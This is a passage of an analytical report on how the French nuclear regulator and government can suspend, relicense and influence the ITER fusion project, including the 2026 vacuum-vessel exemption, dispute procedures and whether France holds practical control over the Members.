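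Under Article 19 of the Headquarters Agreement, either side can take a dispute about the agreement to arbitration once negotiation has failed. France therefore cannot insist on having the final say on what Article 12 means. But the article sets out almost no procedure. It does not specify the number of arbitrators, a deadline, or an outside authority to appoint an arbitrator if one side refuses. The French text requires the parties to meet and agree on these points with a view to a rapid solution, even though their negotiations over the dispute have already failed.

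#### The Conseil d'État

The organisation can also go to a French court. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), which exempted the vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules, states that the operator had two months to challenge it before the Conseil d'État. The organisation had told ASNR in March that it had no comments on the draft, so it had no reason to bring a challenge. But the clause shows that ASNR expects it to have the same remedy as a French operator. Its immunity does not prevent it from suing, because immunity protects it from being sued and the Headquarters Agreement expressly allows it to bring legal proceedings.

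This remedy is stronger than ordinary judicial review. French law gives the court full jurisdiction over most decisions about nuclear installations, so the judges can change a decision as well as annul it. Members might still be uneasy about asking the host's court to settle a dispute with the host. It is also uncertain how far the court would review a suspension that the French authorities based only on the Annex. ASNR cited both the Annex and the Environment Code in its 2026 decision, and a suspension order that cited both would be easier to challenge.

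Outsiders can ask a court to order a suspension. In August 2011 an anti-nuclear association based in Basel, along with several individuals and a German company, asked the Conseil d’État to order the immediate suspension of EDF's Fessenheim plant, near the German border. They had first asked ASN and the ministers, who did not reply. The judges questioned the parties at a special hearing in April 2013. In their judgment that June, they examined the risks of earthquake and flood in detail and found that the authorities had taken these risks into account.

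Neighbours of ITER could try the same route. They would be suing the regulator, which has no immunity in French courts, so the ITER Organization's immunity would not block the case. In principle, a French court could require a suspension that neither the government nor the regulator wanted.

#### The price of changing the rules

There is a financial check on new dismantling rules, because under Article 6 of the Annex France pays the extra cost if its own new rules make dismantling more expensive. Birraux put France's 7 per cent share of the expected dismantling cost at €40 million, which implies a total of about €570 million.

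France also pays if the estimated unit costs of dismantling or waste storage prove wrong, and for "any other change" that its authorities impose. The organisation pays for changes in the research programme or the schedule, and for unexpected events that leave the machine more radioactive than planned.

A suspension could fall under both headings. If French authorities stopped the machine for two years and the delay raised the cost of dismantling, the organisation would have to pay because the schedule had changed, but so would France, because it had imposed the change. Article 6 does not resolve this. A committee with equal numbers from each side advises the Council on who is responsible, and it could easily split evenly.

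In any case, this check is narrow. It might make French officials hesitate before tightening the rules on waste, but it does not compensate the Members for salaries, electricity and lost research time during a suspension.

### If the organisation refused to stop

Suppose it is 2040 and ITER is running on deuterium and tritium. Inspectors conclude that the system for removing tritium from the air no longer meets its requirements. The organisation disagrees and wants to wait for the next planned shutdown. The regulator notifies the organisation of the repairs it must make and allows sixty days. When the deadline passes, the regulator declares the case urgent and orders a suspension, but the Director-General continues the experiments.

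This is unlikely, because he would be breaching his treaty duty to comply with French safety law. But the example shows what would remain if he ignored that duty.

#### What France could do

France could put pressure on the organisation without seizing its property. The regulator could withhold further authorisations. It could also put pressure on the contractors, who work under ordinary French law and have none of the organisation's immunities. Ignoring the regulator's decisions can be a criminal offence, and penalties for nuclear offences under the Environment Code reach €150,000 and three years in prison, so few companies would want to help run a machine under a suspension order.

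Stopping deliveries of tritium would be lawful but slow. The organisation needs French approval for transporting radioactive material, and its exemption from import bans does not cover bans that follow from safety law. Yet the machine burns very little tritium in each experiment. Each fusion reaction releases about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules and uses one tritium nucleus, which weighs 5.0 × 10⁻²⁴ grams. At 500 MW for 400 seconds, the mass burned is

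*m* = (5 × 10⁸ × 400) / (2.8 × 10⁻¹²) × 5.0 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.36 grams

If the organisation held the full 4 kg of tritium its licence allows and recovered all the unburnt fuel, it would have enough for about 11,000 such experiments. In practice, some tritium would stay trapped in the walls and about 5 per cent would decay each year, but a fuel ban could still take years to stop the machine.

Cutting off the electricity would be far quicker. The Annex on Site Support to the ITER Agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2006, requires the host side to provide up to 500 MW for short bursts of demand and 120 MW continuously. The connection runs up to the site boundary, so France could cut the supply without entering the premises. Cutting all of it would be reckless because safety systems need power, but if engineers could withhold only the supply for the bursts, the experiments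 would stop and the rest of the site would keep running.

Euratom, as Host Party, must supply the organisation with electricity for the life of the ITER Agreement. If France cut the supply, it would expose Euratom to a complaint from the other Members. France would reply that the cut was a protective measure under Article 12, and the outcome would depend on how far that article lets the authorities "take" such measures themselves.

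#### What the Members could do

Any Member could first request an extraordinary meeting of the ITER Council. If the Members agreed with France, they could tell the Director-General to comply. Replacing him requires unanimity, so a single Member could keep him in office. Even if most Members sided with him, they could not lawfully vote to defy the order, because a Council decision on a matter under Article 14 needs Euratom's agreement.

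A Member could instead ask for mediation under Article 25 of the ITER Agreement. France is not a party to that agreement, so the dispute would formally be with Euratom or the organisation. The mediator, normally the chair of the Council, must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within another 60. The result is a recommendation, and there is binding arbitration only if the parties to the dispute agree to it.

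Any Member except Euratom could also leave. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the Member gives notice, which is one to two years after the notice if the financial year follows the calendar. A Member that left in 2040 would still owe its contribution to the construction cost and its share of dismantling.

| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Suspension for serious and imminent risk | Immediate |
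| Suspension after a notice | The set period, sixty days in this example |
| Cutting the power for experiments | Hours |
| Blocking tritium deliveries | Possibly years |
| Mediation between Members | Up to 90 days, without a binding result |
| Judgment of the Conseil d'État | 22 months in the Fessenheim case |
| Arbitration under Article 19 | No time limit; probably a year or more |
| Withdrawal of a Member | One to two years |

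The organisation could ask a French judge for an urgent order provisionally lifting the suspension, which can take only weeks. It would have to convince the judge that the suspension's legality was in serious doubt, and the regulator would respond with evidence about a failing tritium system. Article 19 contains no such emergency procedure, and a request for arbitration does not automatically lift the suspension, so the machine would normally stay off during arbitration unless France agreed to restart it.

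## How the licence terms have been renegotiated since 2024

No French authority appears to have suspended ITER, and the regulator has refused only one hold point. Most dealings between the ITER Organization and the regulator concern licence terms that no longer fit the project. The organisation requests a change, the regulator examines it and may attach conditions, and some changes also require a government decree. Many terms have needed changing since 2024 because the machine the Members now plan to run differs from the one France licensed in 2012.

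### The 2024 project plan

Director-General Pietro Barabaschi took a new plan to the ITER Council in June 2024. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) reports that he wanted to "prioritize the start of substantial research operations as rapidly as possible".

The plan divides the experiments into three phases. The first begins with hydrogen plasmas and moves on to deuterium, when the nuclear part of the programme starts. The other two use deuterium and tritium. Before each phase, crews will install and commission the equipment it needs, so some construction will take place between experiments.

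The plan also replaces beryllium with tungsten on the inner wall and on a few diagnostic and heating components that face the plasma. The ITER Organization expects the change to remove almost all of the risk from toxic beryllium and to make the waste easier to manage. But tungsten requires a boronisation system, which introduces a new hazard because it uses diborane, a toxic and flammable gas. The organisation must capture and destroy the diborane before the exhaust reaches the tritium-removal system. Andra, the French radioactive waste agency, has studied the resulting waste and the boron dust and found nothing that would rule out disposal, though it recommended learning more about the material left by the diborane traps.

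### A safety case in stages

The more important change for the licence is that the organisation now proposes to prove ITER's safety phase by phase, using what it learns in one phase to support the safety case for the next. ASNR explains in its review of 2025 that the organisation proposed this because it had difficulty producing a conclusive case for the project's whole lifetime.

The 2012 decree already required separate permissions for deuterium and for tritium, so France had always intended to authorise operation in steps. Under the new proposal, the organisation would also provide its evidence in steps. For example, it could measure how much dust the tungsten wall sheds in hydrogen and deuterium plasmas, then use the measurements in its case for tritium. At present it has to rely on cautious estimates because nobody has run the machine. Several of ASN's objections in 2022 concerned such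 estimates.

The method suits parts that the organisation can still change after the first phase, but it works much less well for the foundation slab, which has to carry whatever shielding the last phase turns out to need. Measurements in the 2030s could come too late to avoid the conflict between shielding and weight that ASN foresaw in 2022.

ASNR has not announced that it accepts the staged approach. It still expects an overall account of the design changes and their effects on the various parts of the project. The organisation must also analyse how each planned or current modification affects nuclear safety, radiation protection and the environment. ASNR said the organisation should apply in 2026 to amend the 2013 resolution, and it wants this information in the application.

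As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced that the organisation has filed that application, though the organisation may have filed it privately. It marked its 2025 request about the vacuum vessel "non-public", and ASNR consulted the public on that request only a year later.

The public documents do not show which terms the organisation will ask to change. It could ask to change the limit on neutron fluence, which its own forecast exceeded in 2022. It could also ask to change deadlines, although some move without an amendment. A 2017 resolution requires an updated safety report two years before first plasma, so when the organisation moved first plasma to 2034, the legal deadline for the report moved to 2032. The organisation plans to finish the update well before then.

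The Members support the approach. In June 2026 the Council said that exchanges with ASNR continued to strengthen confidence in it, and the French text of the statement links the approach to the 2024 plan (ITER Organization, 2026). But the Council's confidence does not bind ASNR.

### The vacuum vessel ruling of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 ASNR granted one large request, agreeing that the rules on nuclear pressure equipment no longer applied to the vacuum vessel. It published both the operator's technical argument and its own experts' criticism of it, so outsiders can follow this negotiation more closely than most.

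#### Why the vessel came under pressure rules

The vessel has two steel walls with water between them. The water cools the structure and helps absorb neutrons. Between experiments, operators heat the water to bake impurities out of the walls. Because the water is under pressure, the space between the walls can legally count as a pressure vessel, like a boiler.

In 2009 the vessel was placed in category IV, the strictest of the four European categories for pressure equipment, and in level N2, the second of three French levels for nuclear equipment. The ITER Organization had proposed this classification. *Exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER* (Martinez, 2025), the document supporting the organisation's request, says the choice was probably pragmatic at the time because it fitted ITER into an existing framework, but concludes that the organisation should never have proposed it.

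ITER Organization's later public statement, *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026), leaves out this history and attributes the classification to practice at fission reactors, where pressure is the dominant load. That fairly describes where the rules came from, but the regulator had not forced them on an unwilling operator.

#### The operator's argument

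The organisation sent its request to the ecology ministry on 5 March 2025. It relied on an existing exclusion in the French Environment Code for casings and machinery designed mainly for strength, rigidity and stability under working loads, where pressure is not a significant design factor. The code gives engines, turbines and pumps as examples.

Martinez argued that electromagnetic forces had determined the thickness of the vessel's walls. The worst case is a vertical displacement event, in which the plasma drifts up or down, touches the wall and collapses. Part of its current then flows through the steel. Because the steel sits in a strong magnetic field, the current pushes on it, with an effect equivalent to a pressure of

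*P* = *J* × *B* × *d*

where *J* is the current density in the wall, *B* the magnetic field and *d* the wall's thickness. With a field of 5 teslas (an illustrative figure) and a wall 60 millimetres thick, a current of about 4.3 million amperes per square metre would push as hard as 13 bar of pressure.

Some parts of the vessel need about 120 millimetres of steel to withstand this. The designers divided the steel into two walls 400 millimetres apart, which keeps the structure from buckling. According to Martinez, the walls and stiffeners would have to be just as thick without water in the vessel. He also reported that the double wall could withstand 48.9 bar at 100°C with no other load, whereas the water reaches at most 18 bar, during baking.

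To compare the two kinds of load, he used the largest strain, or relative deformation, that each produced in a computer model. The displacement event gave 2.533 per cent and the baking pressure 0.5145 per cent. After a correction for the different limits that the design code sets for rare and ordinary events, the ratio was

2.533 / (1.111 × 0.5145) ≈ 4.43

The ratio rose to 14.86 at the lower water pressure during plasma operation. The figure for the displacement event also included the vessel's weight and cooling-water pressure, so the contrast looked slightly larger than it was.

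#### The experts' reply

The ministry passed the request to ASNR on 10 June 2025, and the regulator decided it without a ministerial signature. In September, ASNR's pressure-equipment directorate asked experts in the part of the regulator that took over IRSN's role to check the ratio.

ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128* (2025), dated 16 December, does not accept the operator's comparison because Martinez had used a very rare displacement event. The organisation's own guide to exemptions called for a comparison under normal operating conditions, so the experts wanted a milder event of the kind expected during ordinary running. With that event, the ratio fell from 4.43 to 2.7.

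The largest strains also occurred in small areas and gave little idea of the loads on the rest of the vessel. The experts therefore asked for a second calculation, of stresses rather than strains.

| Load | Highest stress at irregular points | Highest stress in ordinary parts |
|---|---|---|
| Baking pressure, 18 bar | About 50 MPa | About 20 MPa |
| Displacement event, ordinary | Up to 100 MPa | Up to 50 MPa |
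| Displacement event, rare | Up to 150 MPa | Up to 80 MPa |
| Lowest ratio of event to pressure | 2 | 2.5 |

The experts also pointed out that the electromagnetic push was equivalent to at most about 13 bar, which is of the same order as the water pressure. They described a reading of the law that would keep the vessel under the nuclear pressure rules. The relevant section does not specify the kind of pressure, so if its purpose is to prevent a vessel from bursting under any imposed force, electromagnetic forces could count. The experts gave their ratios but did not say whether the vessel qualified for the exclusion, which the pressure-equipment directorate had not asked them to decide.

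#### The decision and its conditions

The organisation had no comments on the draft. The public could comment from 25 March to 8 April 2026. Three commissioners signed the decision six days later, citing the results of the consultation without describing them.

ASNR's main reason was that electromagnetic forces chiefly determined the vessel's design and that the forces from water pressure were small by comparison. It relied on the operator's file and its own experts' opinion. Calling the water-pressure forces small understates them, since they produce up to half as much stress as the electromagnetic forces. The description can reasonably be defended, however, because baking and plasma operation do not happen together. If stress rises in proportion to pressure, the 11 bar used during plasma operation would bring the experts' ratios to about 3.3 and 4.1. ASNR did not make this argument in its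 decision or discuss the other reading of the law.

The decision came with conditions:

- **Defined requirements.** Within 12 months of publication, so by about April 2027, the organisation must list the safety requirements for the vessel and the parts to which each applies. They must rest on recognised codes or standards, with additions where the vessel is unusual.
- **Third-party checks.** An outside body must check manufacture, installation and repairs on those parts. It must hold accreditation under the scheme for nuclear pressure equipment.
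- **Weld defects.** For the welds that join the sectors, the organisation must decide which flaws it will accept. The criterion must reflect current technical practice and be compatible with preventing a sudden rupture.
- **Monitoring in service.** At least 12 months before the first experiments, the organisation must submit a plan for maintenance, inspection and repair. Much of the vessel will be out of reach, so the plan may use accessible "witness" areas to represent the others.
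- **Baking.** The organisation must analyse how its decision to bake the vessel at a lower pressure and temperature affects safety.

The condition on baking addresses the risk that cooler walls may release less of the material trapped in them, including tritium in the later phases. Before making its request, the organisation had lowered the baking pressure to 18 bar. This helped its argument by making water look less important to the design, but it also means the walls are cooler during baking.

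The organisation must also explain how it will move from manufacturing under the pressure rules to the new arrangement. By April 2026 most of the sectors were on site, so the change will matter most for the welds that join them. The organisation must include the list of defined requirements in the file for requirement 174-07 as well, so ASNR will examine the list again when it considers the pending welding authorisation.

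#### What the organisation gained

The organisation can now propose technical rules written for this vessel, including a limit on the size of weld flaws. Barabaschi had made the exclusion a priority soon after he took office in 2022, and he singled out the size of permissible defects when he welcomed the decision. A limit that accepts harmless flaws would avoid repairs in cramped spaces, and the heat from each repair can distort the steel. The Council expected savings in time and money but gave no figures in its statement.

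Some of the conditions resemble what the organisation had offered. Martinez had proposed a strict quality programme, modelled on one of the European procedures for pressure equipment and audited by an inspection body. ASNR made outside checks compulsory and added further requirements. The organisation still has considerable influence over the checks, because it hires the outside body and specifies what to check and how often.

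The vessel remains an element important for protection, so ASNR can still inspect its design, manufacture and condition. In July, the ITER manager responsible for buildings told suppliers that the organisation had defined the quality plan and the checks for manufacture and assembly, but would still have to defend its plan for inspecting the vessel during operation (Belpomo, 2026, *Enjeux ITER*).

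Nine days after the decision, inspectors arrived unannounced and examined changes to several systems, including the one that relieves excess pressure in the vessel (ASNR, 2026). In July, ASNR found that nobody seemed to have formally checked the records of welding settings for the neutral-beam vessels. Staff also could not explain how they made sure that the data in their inspection software matched the original plans. These were faults in other equipment, but the new arrangement for the vacuum vessel will depend on the same organisation's quality controls.

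### The change to the site's legal boundary

A much less hazardous change, enlarging ITER's legal perimeter, had to go to the government. The perimeter is the boundary within which the rules for INB no. 174 apply. During 2025 ASNR was reviewing an application for water use and non-radioactive discharges during construction. As a result of that review, the ITER Organization asked on 1 August to extend the perimeter to include the facilities that handle these discharges and rainwater running off the site.

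French law treats a new perimeter as a modification, which requires a decree issued after an opinion from the regulator, ASNR. The economy minister sent ASNR a draft decree on 23 December. ASNR's *Avis no 2026-AV-021* (2026), issued in February, approves the draft as a suitable change. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the decree.

| Change | Operator's request | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
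|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel leaves pressure rules | 5 March 2025 | The regulator | Agreed with conditions, 14 April 2026 |
| Larger legal perimeter | 1 August 2025 | The government, after the regulator's opinion | Favourable opinion, no published decree found |
| Amended 2013 resolution | Planned for 2026 | The regulator | No announced application |

A few drains therefore needed a ministerial process, while the regulator alone could exempt the first confinement barrier from a whole body of safety rules. The legal form of a change determines who decides on it, and this can have little to do with the danger involved. The operator is responsible for classifying changes correctly, and in December 2025 its own safety inspectors checked how it had classified some of its modifications under the regulator's rules.

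### Adapting fission rules or giving way

The vessel decision is part of a wider debate about whether rules written for fission suit fusion. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) discusses it alongside fusion regulation in the United States and Britain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed a framework that does not depend on the type of fusion machine, and took comments until 27 May 2026. Britain regulates fusion machines the same way it regulates other uses of radioactive material outside the nuclear industry. Andrew Mayall of the UK's Environment Agency called this approach proportionate to the hazards.

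France has made a much smaller change. ITER is still a basic nuclear installation with a creation decree and hold points, and ASNR has removed one component from one set of rules. The ITER organisation hopes for wider effects. Belpomo said that ITER's licensing should serve as a basis for future fusion rules, and the organisation supports an international effort to write engineering standards for tokamaks. It therefore has an interest in presenting the decision as a correction needed for fusion in general.

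On one reading, ASNR is adapting its rules for technical reasons. The exclusion it used was already in French law and covered ordinary machines such as turbines. Its experts checked the operator's figures, revised them down and still found that the electromagnetic load was at least twice the pressure load. ASNR also kept outside checks on the vessel and asked for a weld criterion that guards against sudden rupture. The regulator has not always given the organisation what it wanted. It refused to release the assembly hold point when billions of euros of hardware were already on order or on site (ASN, 2022).

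The other reading is that ITER has become too large for the regulator to refuse. ASNR adopted the organisation's conclusion even though its headline ratio had not held up under review, and described the pressure load as small when ASNR's own experts had not. The staged safety case also came about because the operator had trouble producing the full one. The Members have an interest in lower costs and fewer delays. Belpomo listed "restored confidence" with ASNR and the start of major simplifications among the project's achievements since 2023, alongside repairs and new assembly contracts. An observer could fairly ask whether the regulator had come to share the project's priorities.

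The technical reading explains the vessel decision better. ASNR could have refused the exclusion without stopping ITER, because the organisation had been building the vessel under pressure-equipment rules for years and could have continued at greater cost. Fear of halting the project therefore gave ASNR no reason to grant the request. However, its written reasons do not explain why a ratio of 2 to 2.5 was enough. Outsiders can at least see this gap because the experts' opinion was published.

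The staged safety case is a harder test for ASNR, because refusing it could leave the organisation with no practical way to get a full licence. The evidence will be whether ASNR requires firm answers about the slab, the shielding and the vessel welds before the organisation joins the vessel sectors, or lets it postpone them to a later phase.

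## Whether a power to stop amounts to control

ASNR still has to decide whether the ITER Organization may weld its vacuum vessel together, and it could refuse, as ASN did in 2022. That power may not amount to control, because a regulator can keep a machine switched off and still have little say over what it does once it runs.

### Authority, veto, influence and control

A fire inspector's dealings with a theatre show how four kinds of power differ.

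*Legal authority* is the right to make decisions that others have a duty to obey. The inspector has it over blocked exits but not over the choice of play. *Veto power* is the ability to prevent an action without being able to choose what is done instead. The inspector can keep the theatre closed by withholding a certificate, but the manager still chooses the plays.

*Influence* is the ability to change what others decide without being able to dictate it. The inspector has influence if the manager drops a play with candles in it because he expects trouble from the inspector. *Practical control* is the ability to determine what a facility does, by law or by credible threat, against the wishes of its other owners. An inspector who could get his own play staged by threatening to close the building would have practical control, even without legal authority over the programme.

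A party can hold one of these powers without the others. South Korea made four of the nine vacuum vessel sectors, so it could have stalled assembly of the ring by withholding them, though it had no legal authority to do so. Andra, the French waste agency, could influence the design by recommending more study of the diborane traps, but it could not block anything.

### Three theories of leverage

#### Veto players

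To compare political systems by their capacity to change policy, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as the individuals or groups whose agreement is "required for a change of the status quo". The regulator is a veto player at ITER's hold points, and every Member is one when the ITER Council must decide unanimously.

A veto gives its holder limited say over the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a host wants a machine to run at 300 MW, the owners want 700 MW, and each side prefers outcomes closer to its own figure. If they do not agree, the machine stands idle, at zero. The host then prefers any output between 0 and 600 MW to no agreement, because any such output is closer to 300 MW than zero is.

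If the owners make the proposal, they can propose just under 600 MW and the host will accept. If the host can make a single final offer, it will propose 300 MW and the owners will accept, since an idle machine is worse for them. The right to propose therefore changes the result by almost 300 MW. At ITER the operator holds that right, because it writes the applications and chooses the technical solutions.

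The host could announce in advance that it will refuse anything above 300 MW, but the owners would have good reason to doubt it. If they asked for 500 MW anyway, refusing would leave the host with an idle machine, which it likes less than one running at 500 MW.

#### Hold-up

The economist Oliver Williamson studied partners who cannot easily leave each other. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), he argued that the way people organise business would not matter if they could make and enforce agreements at no cost. They cannot, and in his Nobel lecture he emphasised what happens after they sign. Once one partner has built something that would be worth much less elsewhere, the other can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

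The most that a host could extract in this way is

*H* = *W* − *C* − *S*

where *W* is the value of the finished machine to its owners, *C* the cost of finishing it, and *S* what they would recover by abandoning it. If the machine were worth €10 billion, needed another €4 billion and had a salvage value of €1 billion, the owners would pay up to €5 billion to keep going. The money they have already spent does not appear in the formula. A huge past investment gives the host leverage only if finishing the machine is still worth much more than leaving.

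#### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon described how such leverage changes over time in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, call his the best-known account of dealings between these companies and host governments. Before digging a mine, a company can compare countries and obtain good terms. Once it has invested in the mine, it cannot easily leave, so the government can impose new conditions and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

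In 2005 the Members could still choose between Cadarache and Rokkasho, and Europe made concessions to Japan to win the site. The Members lost that choice once construction began.

The later history fits Vernon's theory less well, because the theory implies that France would tighten its terms. French safety demands did grow after Fukushima, but they grew for other French nuclear operators too. There is no sign that France has raised the number of inspections allowed under the Headquarters Agreement, and the newer French fines do not appear to apply to the ITER Organization. In April 2026 ASNR relaxed an important set of rules. One reason France has not clearly tightened its terms may be that it bound itself by treaty, which a host government dealing with a mining company may not have done.

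### The argument that France controls ITER

These theories suggest an argument with four premises:

1. France can stop the project.
2. The project cannot move.
3. Delay costs the other Members more than it costs France.
4. France can therefore use the threat of delay to steer the project's decisions.

If all four were true, France would have practical control, even though the ITER Agreement gives it no seat on the Council.

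#### France can stop the project

ASN showed in January 2022 that it could stop work at ITER, but it had to give reasons that fell within the fields listed in Article 14 of the ITER Agreement. French administrative courts can annul a decision made for an improper purpose (*détournement de pouvoir*). The ITER Organization could challenge a refusal meant to win contracts for French companies on that ground, or seek arbitration.

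These limits are weaker in practice than on paper, because a first-of-its-kind nuclear machine nearly always has some unresolved safety question that an official could use as a pretext. ASN gave seven grounds in 2022, and ASNR's inspectors made 34 requests in 2025.

The premise also treats France as a single actor. According to a critical review by Ganghof (2003), veto player theories share the assumption that an actor with a veto will use it to further its own interests. Ministers may care about contracts or diplomacy, but the veto at hold points belongs to the commissioners, who are supposed to care about safety and are not allowed to take instructions from ministers.

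Like France, each of ITER's seven Members could stop the project. The Council sets the total budget by unanimity, so any Member could refuse an increase that the project needed to continue. If the power to stop amounted to control, each Member would control ITER against the wishes of the other six, which is impossible. The argument for French control therefore has to rest on its remaining premises.

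#### The project cannot move

The machine would be hard to move because most of its core is already in the pit. Article 1 of the ITER Agreement also names Saint-Paul-lez-Durance as the headquarters, so a move would need an amendment ratified by every party. The European Parliament's research service puts the construction cost at €18 billion to €22 billion (EPRS, 2026).

Much of what the Members have gained from the project, however, is outside Provence. The intellectual property annex to the ITER Agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2006, requires a Member that develops new technology for ITER to license it free of charge to the other Members for publicly sponsored fusion research. Those licences are irrevocable and remain in force after a Member withdraws.

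Contributions in kind also leave factories and skilled workers in the Members' own countries. According to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, Russia set up a plant at Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. Members keep these factories and workers whether or not ITER ever runs, so France could threaten only the future benefits of the finished machine.

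France also depends on the Members to keep contributing to ITER for years, and a Member that felt exploited could pay late or send its best engineers elsewhere. Late payment would breach the treaty, but the treaty does not provide for expelling a Member that pays late.

#### Delay costs the other Members more

Europe pays about five times as much of the construction cost as any other Member. If the Members share the extra cost of a delay in the same way, a delay that costs China €100 million would cost Europe about €500 million, shared between France and its EU partners. A French government that held up ITER to put pressure on China or the United States would therefore do most of the financial damage to its own allies.

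Those allies are already worried about the bill. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). That exceeds the EPRS estimate for all of construction, so the two figures must count different things. Euratom also has "special responsibilities for ensuring the timely implementation" of ITER as Host Party, according to a European legal text on EUR-Lex. A deliberate French delay would put Euratom in a very awkward position with the other six Members.

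France has its own reasons to want the machine finished. *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, visited the site on 16 November 2026 and announced a ten-year national fusion strategy. The French state also helps ITER directly. Grammatico-Vidal describes a High Representative, appointed by the prime minister, who coordinates government services for the project, and a mission under the regional prefect meant to make the project as easy as possible to set up. Agence ITER-France had the job of preparing safety reports for the project, so one French public body helped with the case that another would judge.

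The premise does have some support. A slow project keeps contractors in Provence employed for longer. Under the old estimates given to the National Assembly, France would pay only about €18 million a year of the running costs, and its partners would pay the rest while the machine stood idle.

The premise may therefore hold in cash terms if one compares France with all its partners combined. But a threat works only if France can tolerate a delay longer than they can. France would be waiting for a machine on which it has staked part of its energy research, and it must eventually dismantle whatever is on its soil.

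#### The threat can steer decisions

A threat works only if its target can grant what is demanded, and the ITER Organization often can't. Suppose French officials hinted that the welding authorisation would come sooner if French companies received a larger share of the work. The Director-General could not agree to this alone. The Council can change which Member supplies which components only with the consent of the Members concerned, and it needs unanimity to change the overall cost sharing, so the countries that stood to lose could refuse.

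The Council's rules thus protect ITER from its host rather by accident. Seven governments with vetoes find it hard to change course even when most want to, so they are also hard to pressure. A threat would be more likely to work on matters the Director-General can settle himself, such as the timing of work or the appointment of junior staff. The treaty forbids him to take instructions from any government on such matters, except where French safety law requires it.

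Defenders of the argument can reply that the regulator's independence rests on an ordinary statute. The president appoints most of the commissioners, and Parliament, which voted in 2024 to merge ASN with IRSN, could reorganise the regulator again. The government also signs the decrees that ITER needs for certain changes to its licence.

Parliament has power over the regulator, but that power is poorly suited to this purpose. A law that weakened the regulator would publicly change the oversight of every French nuclear plant. Appointments would change the regulator only slowly, because commissioners serve fixed terms and make decisions together.

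Decrees are a more plausible tool, because they can concern ITER alone and ministers sign them. The request to enlarge the site's perimeter is a minor example, and a request for more time to commission the machine would be a much more serious one. The government would still have to justify a refusal in court, but it could delay its decision and tell the organisation informally what might speed it up.

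### Evidence of licensing for other purposes

The regulator's published reasons concern safety, radiation protection and pressure-equipment law. In its three hold-point decisions and its 2026 ruling on the vacuum vessel, it asked for nothing that would obviously favour French industry or diplomacy. This is weak evidence of proper motives, because officials with improper ones would be unlikely to reveal them in a published letter.

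The circumstances of the 2022 refusal are stronger evidence that ministers were not steering ASN to suit French interests. The faults in the vessel sectors were real, and the organisation spent three years repairing them. The Director-General who received the refusal, Bernard Bigot, had earlier run CEA and served as the French government's High Representative for ITER, so his organisation would have been an odd target for ministers trying to favour France.

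Safety decisions can still affect the research. ASN's 2022 concern about the weight of the shielding, for example, might lead to fewer experiments, but the organisation and its Council would choose which ones to drop.

### Russia's membership after 2022

Russia remains a full Member of ITER, even though its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave France and its allies a strong reason to want it out. If France had practical control of ITER as host, this was an obvious occasion to use it.

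The treaty makes removing Russia almost impossible, because it has no expulsion clause and Russia could block an amendment to add one. Dan Jørgensen, the EU energy commissioner, confirmed in July 2025 that Russia could not be excluded, according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. He was answering a question from members of the European Parliament, *Russia’s involvement in ITER* (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025), which called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would endanger the whole project.

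Sanctions affected Russia's contribution, though not through the nuclear licence. In July 2022 a senior official at Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency, said that restrictions on Russian ships would probably delay ITER, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). The project was technically exempt from sanctions. A 200-tonne Russian magnet coil eventually left St Petersburg for France, according to Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*. Director-General Pietro Barabaschi admitted to "some difficulties" in an October 2024 interview carried by SpaceWar.

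Cooperation has since become closer. In June 2026 Barabaschi visited St Petersburg and signed an agreement on joint research and training with the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear research centre (ITER, 2026). On 2 December the institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, according to Prime's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026). Kovalchuk has an interest in making Russia look welcome. The Council would have to approve any senior appointments, and the French government has no vote on them.

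None of these accounts mentions an attempt to use the licence against Russia. ASN's refusal was not a response to the invasion, which came a month later. France may never have wanted Russia to leave, so the lack of an attempt does not prove that France lacked control. Russia makes switchgear, busbars and parts of the system that protects the magnets, and replacing them would have added cost and delay. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes continued reliance on Russian technology as a dilemma for the EU, which suggests that the motives were mixed.

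At ITER, the French regulator cannot use the licence against a single Member. If it refuses to release a hold point, it stops the project for all seven, and it has no way to suspend one Member's vote or share.

In theory, the regulator could have taken a more selective measure and refused to accept Russian safety equipment. The ITER Organization has had to inspect the Russian agency remotely, so the regulator could have argued that nobody had adequately checked the equipment. Refusing it would have hurt Russia more than the other members and rested on a respectable safety concern. French inspectors instead examined the earthquake qualification of the Russian electronics, as they might have done with any supplier's.

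*The unpeaceful atom* (European Pravda, 2026) contrasts ITER's treatment of Russia with CERN's. CERN's Council let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which it could do because Russia had never been a member state. France is a host of both laboratories, but Russia is out of CERN and still in ITER because their membership terms differ.

### How French leverage could grow

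The record so far indicates that the regulator has a strong veto and considerable influence over how the ITER Organization designs, checks and documents its machine. It contains no known case in which France made the Members adopt a policy they opposed for reasons unrelated to safety, so practical control remains unproven. France's best opportunity to gain more power will come in the 2030s, when several legal deadlines fall close together.

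| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2034 | Latest date for the Council to set up a committee on extending the ITER Agreement |
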